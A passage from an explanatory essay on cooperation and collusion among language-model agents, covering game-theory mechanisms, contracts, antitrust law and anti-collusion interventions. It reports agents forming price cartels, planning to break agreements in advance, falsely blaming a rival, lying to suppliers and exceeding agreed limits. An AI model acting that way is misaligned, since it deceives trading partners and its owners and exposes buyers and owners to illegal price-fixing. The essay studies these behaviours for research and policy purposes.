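Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among selfish players in these games, though some work only if the game is expected to last long enough. Differences in the results therefore reflect how well the models used each arrangement. Contracts did best on average, but they improved little on repetition in the prisoner's dilemma and did worse than repetition in the trust game. They helped most in the public goods game, where withholding a contribution also punishes the player who did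 nothing wrong, and in the traveler's dilemma, where players have more than two choices.

### Repetition with the same partner

In the repeated games, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one and showed the last three rounds. Cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma can last if that chance is at least 50%, according to the discount-factor condition. Tewolde and colleagues also tried 70% and 90%, which made little difference. Both are well above 50%, so the small difference doesn't show that the models ignore the future.

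Other evidence suggests that language models may pay little attention to whether the game will continue. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which they cooperated at high rates almost regardless of the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. In people, the chance of another round influences cooperation more than anything else. A long future gives an agent a good reason to keep its word, but its owner's partners can't assume that the agent will act on it.

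Cooperation could increase if firms stop using agents that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly increasing the population share of models that earned more than average. With repetition, the average score rose from 59% to 99%, almost the same as with contracts. Without any such mechanism, it fell from 7% to 2%, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared from the population. But the simulation only changed the shares of the same six models, and a firm could also switch to a new model that is better at exploiting cooperative partners.

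### Reputation across partners

In the reputation games, each agent met a randomly chosen partner every round and saw that partner's recent moves. Cooperation was much lower than in the repeated games, where partners were fixed. This may be because the partners changed, or because the agents had more trouble interpreting the records, which also differed between the two kinds of game.

A record of moves can be misleading because an agent that defects to punish a known cheat may look like a cheat to anyone who sees only the defection. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* distinguishes first-order reputation, which depends only on an agent's own moves, from second-order reputation, which also depends on whom it was playing. CoopEval's longer records contained the information needed for second-order reputation, yet the agents cooperated less when they had these records. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation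 Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra detail became clutter and that the agents had no shared norm for interpreting it. He cautions that other ways of showing reputations might work better.

The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a bad record had consequences. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Nobody has a history in the first round, so this could simply mean that agents start out more cooperative. If agents treated later newcomers equally well, though, a seller would gain little by protecting its reputation.

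Reputation also depends on who observes a breach. CoopEval recorded every move correctly, but in most markets only the buyer and seller know whether they kept a deal, and everyone else relies on their reports. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites theoretical work that found several well-known reputation rules become unstable when observers have different, error-prone information, and an experiment in which people acted on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable.

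False reports weaken an agent's reason to keep its promises, because they also punish agents that kept theirs. Suppose a bad report costs a seller $100 in lost business. If partners report every breach and falsely accuse 10% of honest sellers, a seller expects to lose $100 by breaking a promise and $10 by keeping it, a difference of $90. If partners report only 60% of breaches and falsely accuse 30% of honest sellers, the difference falls to $30. A seller that could gain $50 by breaking its promise would then break it, though it would have kept it in the first market.

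In the vending games, Sol reported Opus for matching a price cut that Sol itself had made. A reputation system built on complaints would have recorded Opus as the offender.

A record is also useful only if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. An agent that can freely change its name can break its word and lose only the advantage its old name had over a new one. If a firm keeps its name but changes the model behind it, for example from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the old record may not describe the new model. The record therefore has to give the model version and, if possible, the model's instructions.

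A firm could partly rebuild the record after an update by running the new version against the same simple opponents as the old one. Affonso used 13 such opponents, including tit-for-tat and a program that always defects once the other player has defected. These programs follow the same rules against every model, which makes versions easier to compare.

### Programs that can read each other

Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that players could make their promises checkable before anyone acts. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by switching to a different program.

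*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains this with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the two-price market, two sellers that submit CliqueBot each charge $2.50 and earn $225. If seller A submits any other program, seller B's CliqueBot charges $2.00 and A can earn at most $200. A therefore has no reason to deviate, even if the two sellers never meet again.

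CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves exactly like it if that program's code has one extra blank line. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this by searching for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

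Two DupocBots cooperate with each other when the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. If a short enough proof that they both cooperate existed, both would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this if-then statement, and by a result in logic called Löb's theorem, that is enough to prove that they cooperate.

A program can also simulate the other program and copy its move. If both always did this, the simulations would never end, so the program instead cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. In the two-price market with ε at 0.1, a seller that always charges $2.00 earns an average of $205 (0.1 × $250 + 0.9 × $200), less than the $225 it would earn by cooperating. Always charging $2.00 earns no more than cooperating as long as ε is at most one half. This is the same threshold as in the repeated game, with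 1 − ε in place of the discount factor. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) credits Oesterheld with proving in 2019 that these programs correspond to repeated games.

Reading arbitrary code is much harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

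### Why a model and its prompt are not enough

A language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its prompt also form a program, but a rival would learn much less from reading them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Rivals also rarely see the weights. Duclaux and colleagues point out that rivals can often only send a deployed model questions and read its replies.

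Such questions cover only the situations the rival thought of. The agent's price in October may depend on hundreds of messages written after March. Some models also give different answers to the same prompt, and the owner can rewrite the prompt an hour after the rival has inspected it.

Knowing that two agents are similar is a weaker substitute for reading their code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt told agents what percentage of the other agent's decision-making matched their own. Cooperation generally rose with the percentage, but Tewolde reports that it mattered little whether the figure came from a relevant test or an arbitrary one. A rival could exploit this by claiming to be very similar.

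### Language models as authors and readers

A language model could instead help by reading a simpler program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. A program that cooperates for ten rounds can still defect in round 11, so a firm would need to ask the model about the particular deal it is considering.

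Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximize payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each program could read its opponent's code while running, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every ten-round game.

The honest agents lost a little to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game, then relied more on how the opponents had behaved. The cooperation in later games is therefore closer to that of ordinary repeated games than to Tennenholtz's idea, in which programs check each other's code before acting.

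Glass had players publish their strategies in English instead of code. One player could split a sum or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and carried out the first player's strategy. Strategies that shared only with cooperative players did best. Unlike CliqueBot, a strategy written in English can be reworded without losing its partners, but the reader may misunderstand it. Receiving a share was worth about five times what the giver lost by sharing, so a cooperative player mistaken for a selfish one could lose heavily.

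In all these games, somebody other than the players ran the published strategy. A firm could imitate this by having its model write a short program to set its prices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had models write strategies first in prose and then in Python, and kept each program fixed during play. A rival could check a short program line by line instead of trusting the agent, but it would still have to rely on a platform to guarantee that the firm runs the program unchanged.

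### Mediators

Like the price-setting mediator described earlier, CoopEval's mediators make moves for the players that delegate to them. Each agent proposed a mediator by stating which move the mediator would make for each possible number of delegating players. The agents then voted, and the researchers picked the winner at random from the proposals with the most votes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates only if both players delegate to it. A mediator that always cooperates would fail, because a player could choose not to delegate, defect and get 3 points.

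In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators were sound, meaning that neither player could gain by staying out if the other delegated. The rate was about a fifth lower in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which is the main reason mediators did worse than contracts. A firm whose partner uses a weak model may therefore benefit little from a well-designed mediator.

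### Contracts

CoopEval's contracts take effect only if every player signs. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. One player's payoffs change as follows:

| What the two players do | Payoff without the contract | Payment | Payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | None | 2 |
| This player defects, the other cooperates | 3 | Pays 2 | 1 |
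| This player cooperates, the other defects | 0 | Receives 2 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | The payments cancel out | 1 |

Defecting normally gains a player 1 point whatever the other does, but under the contract it loses the player 1 point. Neither player has to trust the other or expect to meet again, and any payment above 1 point would be enough to make defecting a loss.

This assumes that someone always collects the payment, as CoopEval's software did. If a court or platform collects it only some of the time, a payment of 2 points deters defection only when the chance of collection is above one half. A payment of 10 points would deter it even with a chance just above one in ten, provided the other player has enough points to pay. Weak enforcement can therefore do a lot to deter defection if the penalty is large compared with the gain from cheating.

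The models wrote good contracts for the simpler games. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. In the trust game, most models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

A contract that increases the total payoff can still be a bad deal for one side. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's figure has a large margin of error, but an owner should still check what its agent agrees to give up, as well as whether the other side will comply.

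Agents can also sign contracts and then break them. *FRP-38*, a project report posted on the forum of the crypto research group Flashbots, describes early experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Binding agreements greatly increased cooperation in simple games, but the results were mixed in complex ones. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents several times accepted limits on their harvest, exceeded them and paid the penalty. The penalty compensates the other side but doesn't ensure that an agent understands its own agreement.

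### A test before relying on a promise

When a deal has no enforcer, an agent's owner can still estimate whether the other side has a reason to keep its promise. The estimate depends on how much the other side would gain by breaking the promise, how soon anyone would notice, how much it would lose from the response, and how much longer the two sides will deal with each other. The other agent's record gives some idea of whether it acts on such reasons.

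In this invented example, a coffee roaster's agent promises to deliver a certain grade of beans to a café chain every week for 26 weeks. Nobody will enforce the promise. The chain pays on delivery and tests a sample every fourth week.

| What the café chain needs to know | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Roaster's gain from sending cheaper beans | $500 a week |
| Time until the chain notices | Up to four weeks |
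| Cost to the roaster if the chain leaves | $300 for each remaining week |
| Length of the agreement | 26 weeks |
| Record of the roaster's model | No early breach in 30 similar agreements |

If the roaster sends cheaper beans from the start, it gains $2,000 before the first test and then loses $300 a week for 22 weeks, or $6,600, so it does better to keep its promise. If it waits until after the test in week 16, it still gains $2,000 by week 20 but then loses only six weeks of business, worth $1,800. If the roaster cares only about profit, the chain can rely on its promise for the first 16 weeks but not for the last ten.

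The chain can fix most of this by testing every week from week 17. The roaster would then gain $500 from one bad delivery but lose $300 in each later week, so cheating in any week up to week 24 would lose it money. For the last two deliveries, the chain could test the beans before paying, so the roaster would gain nothing by cheating.

The threat to leave also has to be believable. Suppose the cheaper beans cost the chain $600 a week in lost sales, while another supplier would charge $200 a week more. The chain would rather leave than keep receiving bad beans. But if the roaster apologized and offered to return to the agreed grade, staying would save the chain $200 a week, so the roaster may expect to be forgiven. The chain should decide in advance what it will do and tell the roaster. It should also spell out the grade, since two models may interpret the same promise differently.

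The record matters because language models don't always follow their incentives, and some broke announcements even when it cost them money. A model that breaks one agreement in ten would still go thirty agreements without an early breach about 4% of the time. Even that breach rate would be acceptable here. If the roaster keeps its promise for 16 weeks, the chain saves $3,200 compared with the other supplier. If the roaster cheats from the start, the chain loses $400 a week for four weeks, or $1,600. Relying on the promise is therefore worthwhile unless the chance that the roaster cheats from the start is above two-thirds.

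But if one bad delivery could make customers ill, the chain should insist on a contract or test every delivery before using it, however good the roaster's record. If the roaster switches to a new model in week 9, its incentives stay the same but its record no longer applies, so the chain would be wise to start weekly tests then instead of waiting until week 17.

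## Whether breaking a price-fixing agreement is a fault

When a coffee roaster keeps its promise to a café chain, nobody else is worse off. But when competing sellers keep to an agreed price floor, buyers pay more, and competition law usually forbids such agreements. An evaluation that penalizes agents only for breaking price floors will therefore give its best scores to agents that help keep prices high.

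Suppose both sellers in the two-price market have agreed to charge $2.50. One breaks the agreement, and from then on both charge $2.00. Together, the sellers lose $50 a week. The buyers save $150 a week on the 300 bottles they were already buying and gain about $25 from another 100 bottles that were not worth $2.50 to them. The breach therefore leaves buyers and sellers together about $125 a week better off.

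### What a breach might show

Breaking a price-fixing agreement could be evidence that an agent's other promises are unreliable too. An agent that can write one thing to a cartel partner while planning another could do the same to a supplier. But an honest agent has a reason to break a cartel promise that it doesn't have for a delivery promise, because it ought to leave a scheme once it realizes the scheme is illegal. Leaving for that reason is weak evidence about whether it will deliver coffee on time.

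A breach can benefit buyers by restoring competition, as when the price falls from $2.50 to $2.00. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent cut in the vending market took its rivals' customers but saved those customers little. A cut that small helps buyers substantially only if further cuts follow.

A third position is that making the agreement is itself the fault. By this standard, Claude Opus 5's worst result is that it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, and its 11 broken truces matter less. This position is also the closest to the law.

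### The law in outline

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Since the Supreme Court's *Socony-Vacuum* decision (1940), price fixing has been unlawful in itself. Prosecutors don't have to show that the agreed price was unreasonable or that the sellers ever charged it, because the offense is complete once they agree.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Price fixing restricts competition by its object, so the European Commission needn't prove that prices rose. In the cartonboard cases (1998), the court now called the General Court refused to excuse firms that hadn't followed the agreed prices. It observed that a firm that cheats may simply be exploiting the cartel for its own benefit, which describes Sol's one-cent cut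 well. However, the Commission's 2006 penalty guidelines allow a lower fine for a firm that proves it competed instead of applying the agreement.

Both legal systems treat an agreement to divide up products much like an agreement on prices, so Opus 5 was wrong to reason that a product split involved no anticompetitive agreement. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also proposed price floors after recognizing that they could be illegal.

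Tacit collusion is usually lawful. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful". That same year, the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of the Commission's wood pulp decision, holding that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them. A court would also struggle to say what sellers should do instead, since any sensible seller considers its rivals' prices.

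Software makes this line harder to draw. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its pricing software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), no landlord had explicitly agreed to fix prices. But the landlords shared a software supplier, and separate agents in the pricing experiments have no such link. A columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint, who worried nine years ago that the law could not be applied to collusion between algorithms, now worries that it may be applied too broadly.

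A firm that uses an agent is responsible for the agreements the agent makes, because software is not a legal person. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that firms can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set their prices. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an American appeals court held a company liable for an antitrust violation by an employee who had acted against instructions. It is less certain how far courts will extend that rule to software, especially in criminal cases, which require proof of intent.

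Enforcement also depends on who is in charge. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2025), Abigail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, promised tougher action against AI-driven price coordination. She resigned in February 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), but her acting successor has also promised "aggressive enforcement" against antitrust crimes.

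### Refusing, changing course and planning to cheat

A count of broken truces merges several kinds of conduct that differ both in law and in what they reveal about the agent.

| What the agent does | Makes an unlawful agreement | Deceives its partners | Adds to the count of broken truces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to agree | No | No | No |
| Agrees and keeps to the price | Yes | No | No |
| Agrees sincerely and later cuts | Yes | Only if it hides the cut | Yes |
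| Agrees while planning to cut | Usually | Yes | Yes, once it cuts |

An agent that refuses every price-fixing agreement and an agent that joins and keeps every one both score zero on broken truces, but only the first stays within the law.

An agent that refuses a price-fixing proposal should do so explicitly. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system sent the Lithuanian travel agencies that used it a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the message to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. An agent that reads a proposed price floor and doesn't answer may therefore expose its owner to liability.

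An agent that agrees to fix prices and then changes its mind should also tell the other parties. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that a firm can withdraw by acting against the agreement's purpose and communicating those acts in a way likely to reach the other members. An email announcing a return to independent pricing would fit that description. It wouldn't undo the original agreement, but it would distinguish a change of mind from cheating. Opus 5 sent Kimi no such notice when it broke their truce.

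Planning the breach in advance adds deception to the unlawful agreement. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 did this with an agreement on minimum prices. Sol may have done the same, but the timing of its price cut alone doesn't prove that it planned the breach.

Concern for buyers can't justify a false promise to fix prices. An agent that refuses to join the agreement can charge $2.14, or $1.60, just as freely as one that joins and cheats. The false promise may even hurt buyers, because the other sellers trust it and raise their prices.

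### A penalty for high prices

If the fault lies in colluding, a regulator or developer might try to prevent collusion instead of waiting for a colluder to cheat. Garra tested three ways to do so in the standard simulated market, with two sellers that ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and couldn't communicate. Garra ran each condition seven times with each of the two instructions that Fish and colleagues used, for 300 periods per run.

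The main intervention deducted a penalty from each seller's profit. It follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine doesn't change it.

Garra's penalty has two parts. The detection probability depends on an index z, which is 0 when the average price is competitive ($1.47) and 1 when it is at the monopoly level ($1.93). From period 25 on, the probability is

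0.02 + 0.8 × (average z over the last 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in z since the last period).

The terms in brackets count as zero if they are negative, and the total can't exceed 1. The damages accumulate separately for each seller:

damages now = 0.9 × previous damages + 0.15 × overcharge × units sold,

where the overcharge is the amount by which the seller's price exceeds the competitive price. In each period, the seller loses the detection probability times its accumulated damages. The simulation deducts this expected amount every time and never draws a random fine. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only their profit after the deduction.

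Suppose both sellers hold the monopoly price for a long time. The detection probability settles at 0.66 and each seller's damages at about $24.70, so each loses an average of about $16.30 of its $33.75 profit per period. That leaves $17.40, less than the $22.30 it would earn by competing. If both instead charged $1.65, each would keep about $26.90 after the penalty. The penalty therefore makes full monopoly pricing less profitable than competing, but the sellers can still gain by colluding at a lower price.

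The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods.

| Condition | Instruction warning about profitability | Instruction noting that undercutting sells more |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1.73 | $1.40 |
| Prompt mentions a regulator | $1.58 | $1.45 |
| Penalty deducted from profit | $1.51 | $1.43 |

Under the instruction with the warning about profitability, the penalty brought prices close to the competitive level. All seven runs had ended above that level without an intervention, but only three did with the penalty. Under the other instruction, prices were below the competitive level from the start, so the penalty had little to correct.

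These differences are tentative. Garra's significance tests compare the two instructions within each condition, but don't compare runs with and without the penalty. With seven runs per cell, the 7-cent gap between the penalty and the mention of a regulator could be due to chance. Prices also fell well below $1.65, which would still have been more profitable, so the sellers may have stopped coordinating or may never have found that price.

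Sellers' punishment of rivals didn't clearly weaken with the penalty. Garra estimated how much a seller's price moved with its rival's previous price, the measure Fish and colleagues used. Over periods 101 to 300, the estimate rose from 0.17 without the penalty to 0.43 with it under the warning about profitability, but fell from 0.42 to 0.18 under the other instruction. Ordinary competition also produces positive values, so even a fall under both instructions would have been hard to interpret. Garra counted 670 sentences about price wars with the penalty and 1,610 without it, but the second count appears to come from three times as many runs.

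The experiment also reverses the legal rule. Garra's penalty applies to sellers that charge high prices without ever having communicated, and would spare a cartel whose members all ignored the agreed price. The experiment could help a regulator that wanted to act against tacit collusion, but it doesn't show whether fines would stop agents from making agreements.

Garra's third intervention was a new seller that charged a random price between $1.43 and $1.52. The two language-model sellers' average price fell to $1.33 under one instruction and $1.29 under the other, both below the competitive price for a market that includes the new seller. A regulator would find it harder to supply a new competitor than to impose a penalty.

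Evidence on telling agents not to collude is mixed. Garra's mention of a regulator helped somewhat, while Lee describes an earlier study in which enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that patient pairs given a plain instruction to avoid collusion scored −29% on its measure of price elevation. Without the instruction, patient pairs scored +22% with DeepSeek-R1 and +57% with GPT-5-mini. Agents that cared only about the present scored almost the same with the instruction (−28%), so it may have led agents to price low, which would lose their owners money, instead of pricing independently.

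### Training sellers not to retaliate

Sivachandran and Paleja target the threat that sustains an agreement rather than the price. Their method, CURB, changes how Q-learning sellers learn. These sellers are the simple table-based algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied, not language models.

CURB compares how often a seller charges each price after its rival has cut its price with how often it does so after the rival has not. Suppose a seller charges $1.90 in 90% of periods and $1.50 in 10% when its rival's last price was high, but $1.90 in 30% and $1.50 in 70% after a cut. The total variation distance between these two sets of frequencies is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. CURB multiplies this distance by a chosen penalty strength and subtracts the result from the seller's reward, so a seller that ignores its rival's cuts loses nothing. With monopoly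 profit scaled to 1 and a strength of 0.5, the seller in this example loses 0.3.

That alone could leave both sellers at the monopoly price, with neither responding to the other. So every 100 periods, CURB also adds five invented experiences in which the seller cut its price and its rival did not retaliate, which teaches the seller that price cuts are profitable.

Over 20 training runs, the sellers' profits fell from 88% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to less than 1%. The penalty alone caused only part of this drop, and the invented experiences alone caused almost none of it. In another test, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price. Its rival normally followed the cut, and both prices then recovered. After training with a penalty strength of 0.5, the rival no longer responded.

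Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a strong enough penalty rules out any stable two-seller outcome that depends on punishment. Their formula requires a penalty strength of at least about 1 in this market, but they used at most 0.5, so their good results are experimental and do not follow from the proof.

CURB changes the reward during learning, so applying the idea to language models would take more than a new prompt. A developer could add a similar penalty when training a model in simulated markets, but nobody has shown that it would work. There might also be little punishment to remove. Lee's sellers rarely responded to an undercut after the early periods, yet their prices often stayed high. Sivachandran and Paleja acknowledge that they don't know whether their signal would help when something other than punishment sustains collusion.

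### The effect on lawful promises

Retaliation also protects lawful agreements. The café chain can rely on the roaster partly because the chain will leave if the beans get worse. An agent trained never to respond to a partner's breach would keep buying the worse beans, and a roaster that knew this would have less reason to deliver good ones. Such an agent could be a poor choice for managing a contract even if it were always honest.

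Sivachandran and Paleja argue that a designer can avoid this by choosing which actions count as defection, so that the penalty applies only to coordination that harms outsiders. They didn't test this. In their experiments, defection meant a price below the recent median or, in a market where firms choose quantities, output above the median. The agents had no lawful agreement to break.

Training could also change whether the agent keeps its commitments. If a developer rewards low prices after an agent has accepted a price floor, this most directly teaches the agent to agree and then cheat. Rewarding the agent for explicitly refusing avoids this, but the agent could generalize too broadly and become reluctant to commit to anything with another firm. Lu and colleagues' moral sellers showed how a preference trained in one game can produce unexpected behavior in another.

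We might expect less spillover to legal agreements because models learn from text that distinguishes cartels from contracts, and an agent that declines an illegal deal out of respect for the law has a reason to honor a legal one. But it isn't always obvious which agreements are legal. The antitrust publication ProMarket argues that even an alliance of AI companies formed to guard against catastrophic risks could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

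In the vending games, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every cartel but deceived its suppliers, which shows only that a model can refuse to collude and still be dishonest. Andon Labs says GPT-6 Sol, which also joined no cartels, is the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers. GPT-5.5 had joined cartels but quoted suppliers real prices. However, many other things changed between those two versions, and Opus 5 both joined cartels and lied to suppliers, so there is no basis for blaming the lying on training against collusion.

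### A matched test

To test whether a commitment's lawfulness affects whether models keep it, an experimenter could give the same models a lawful and an unlawful version. In the unlawful version, two competing sellers promise each other to charge $2.50. In the lawful version, two manufacturers promise to send each other parts of an agreed grade every week. Both versions use the payoffs of the two-price market, with sending cheaper parts replacing charging $2.00 in the lawful version. The number of rounds, message format and information about past conduct should also match.

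Unlike the price agreement, the parts agreement is legal and harms no buyers. A third version could separate these two differences. In *Copperweld* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under Section 1. The experimenter could therefore keep the price agreement unchanged but have the agents sell for a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, each scored on its own profit. Buyers would pay just as much, but the agreement would be lawful under Section 1. An agent that keeps this promise more often than the cartel promise is responding to the law or to common ownership, not to the harm to buyers.

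The experimenter would record whether each agent refuses, what its private plan contains when it agrees, and what it then does. The test still works if a model refuses every cartel, because it compares how often the model breaks lawful promises before and after training against collusion, with everything else about the model unchanged. Telling a breach rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 independent agreements in each group. The experimenter should also have the other manufacturer send bad parts in some runs, to see whether the trained agent still objects, demands a remedy or finds another supplier.
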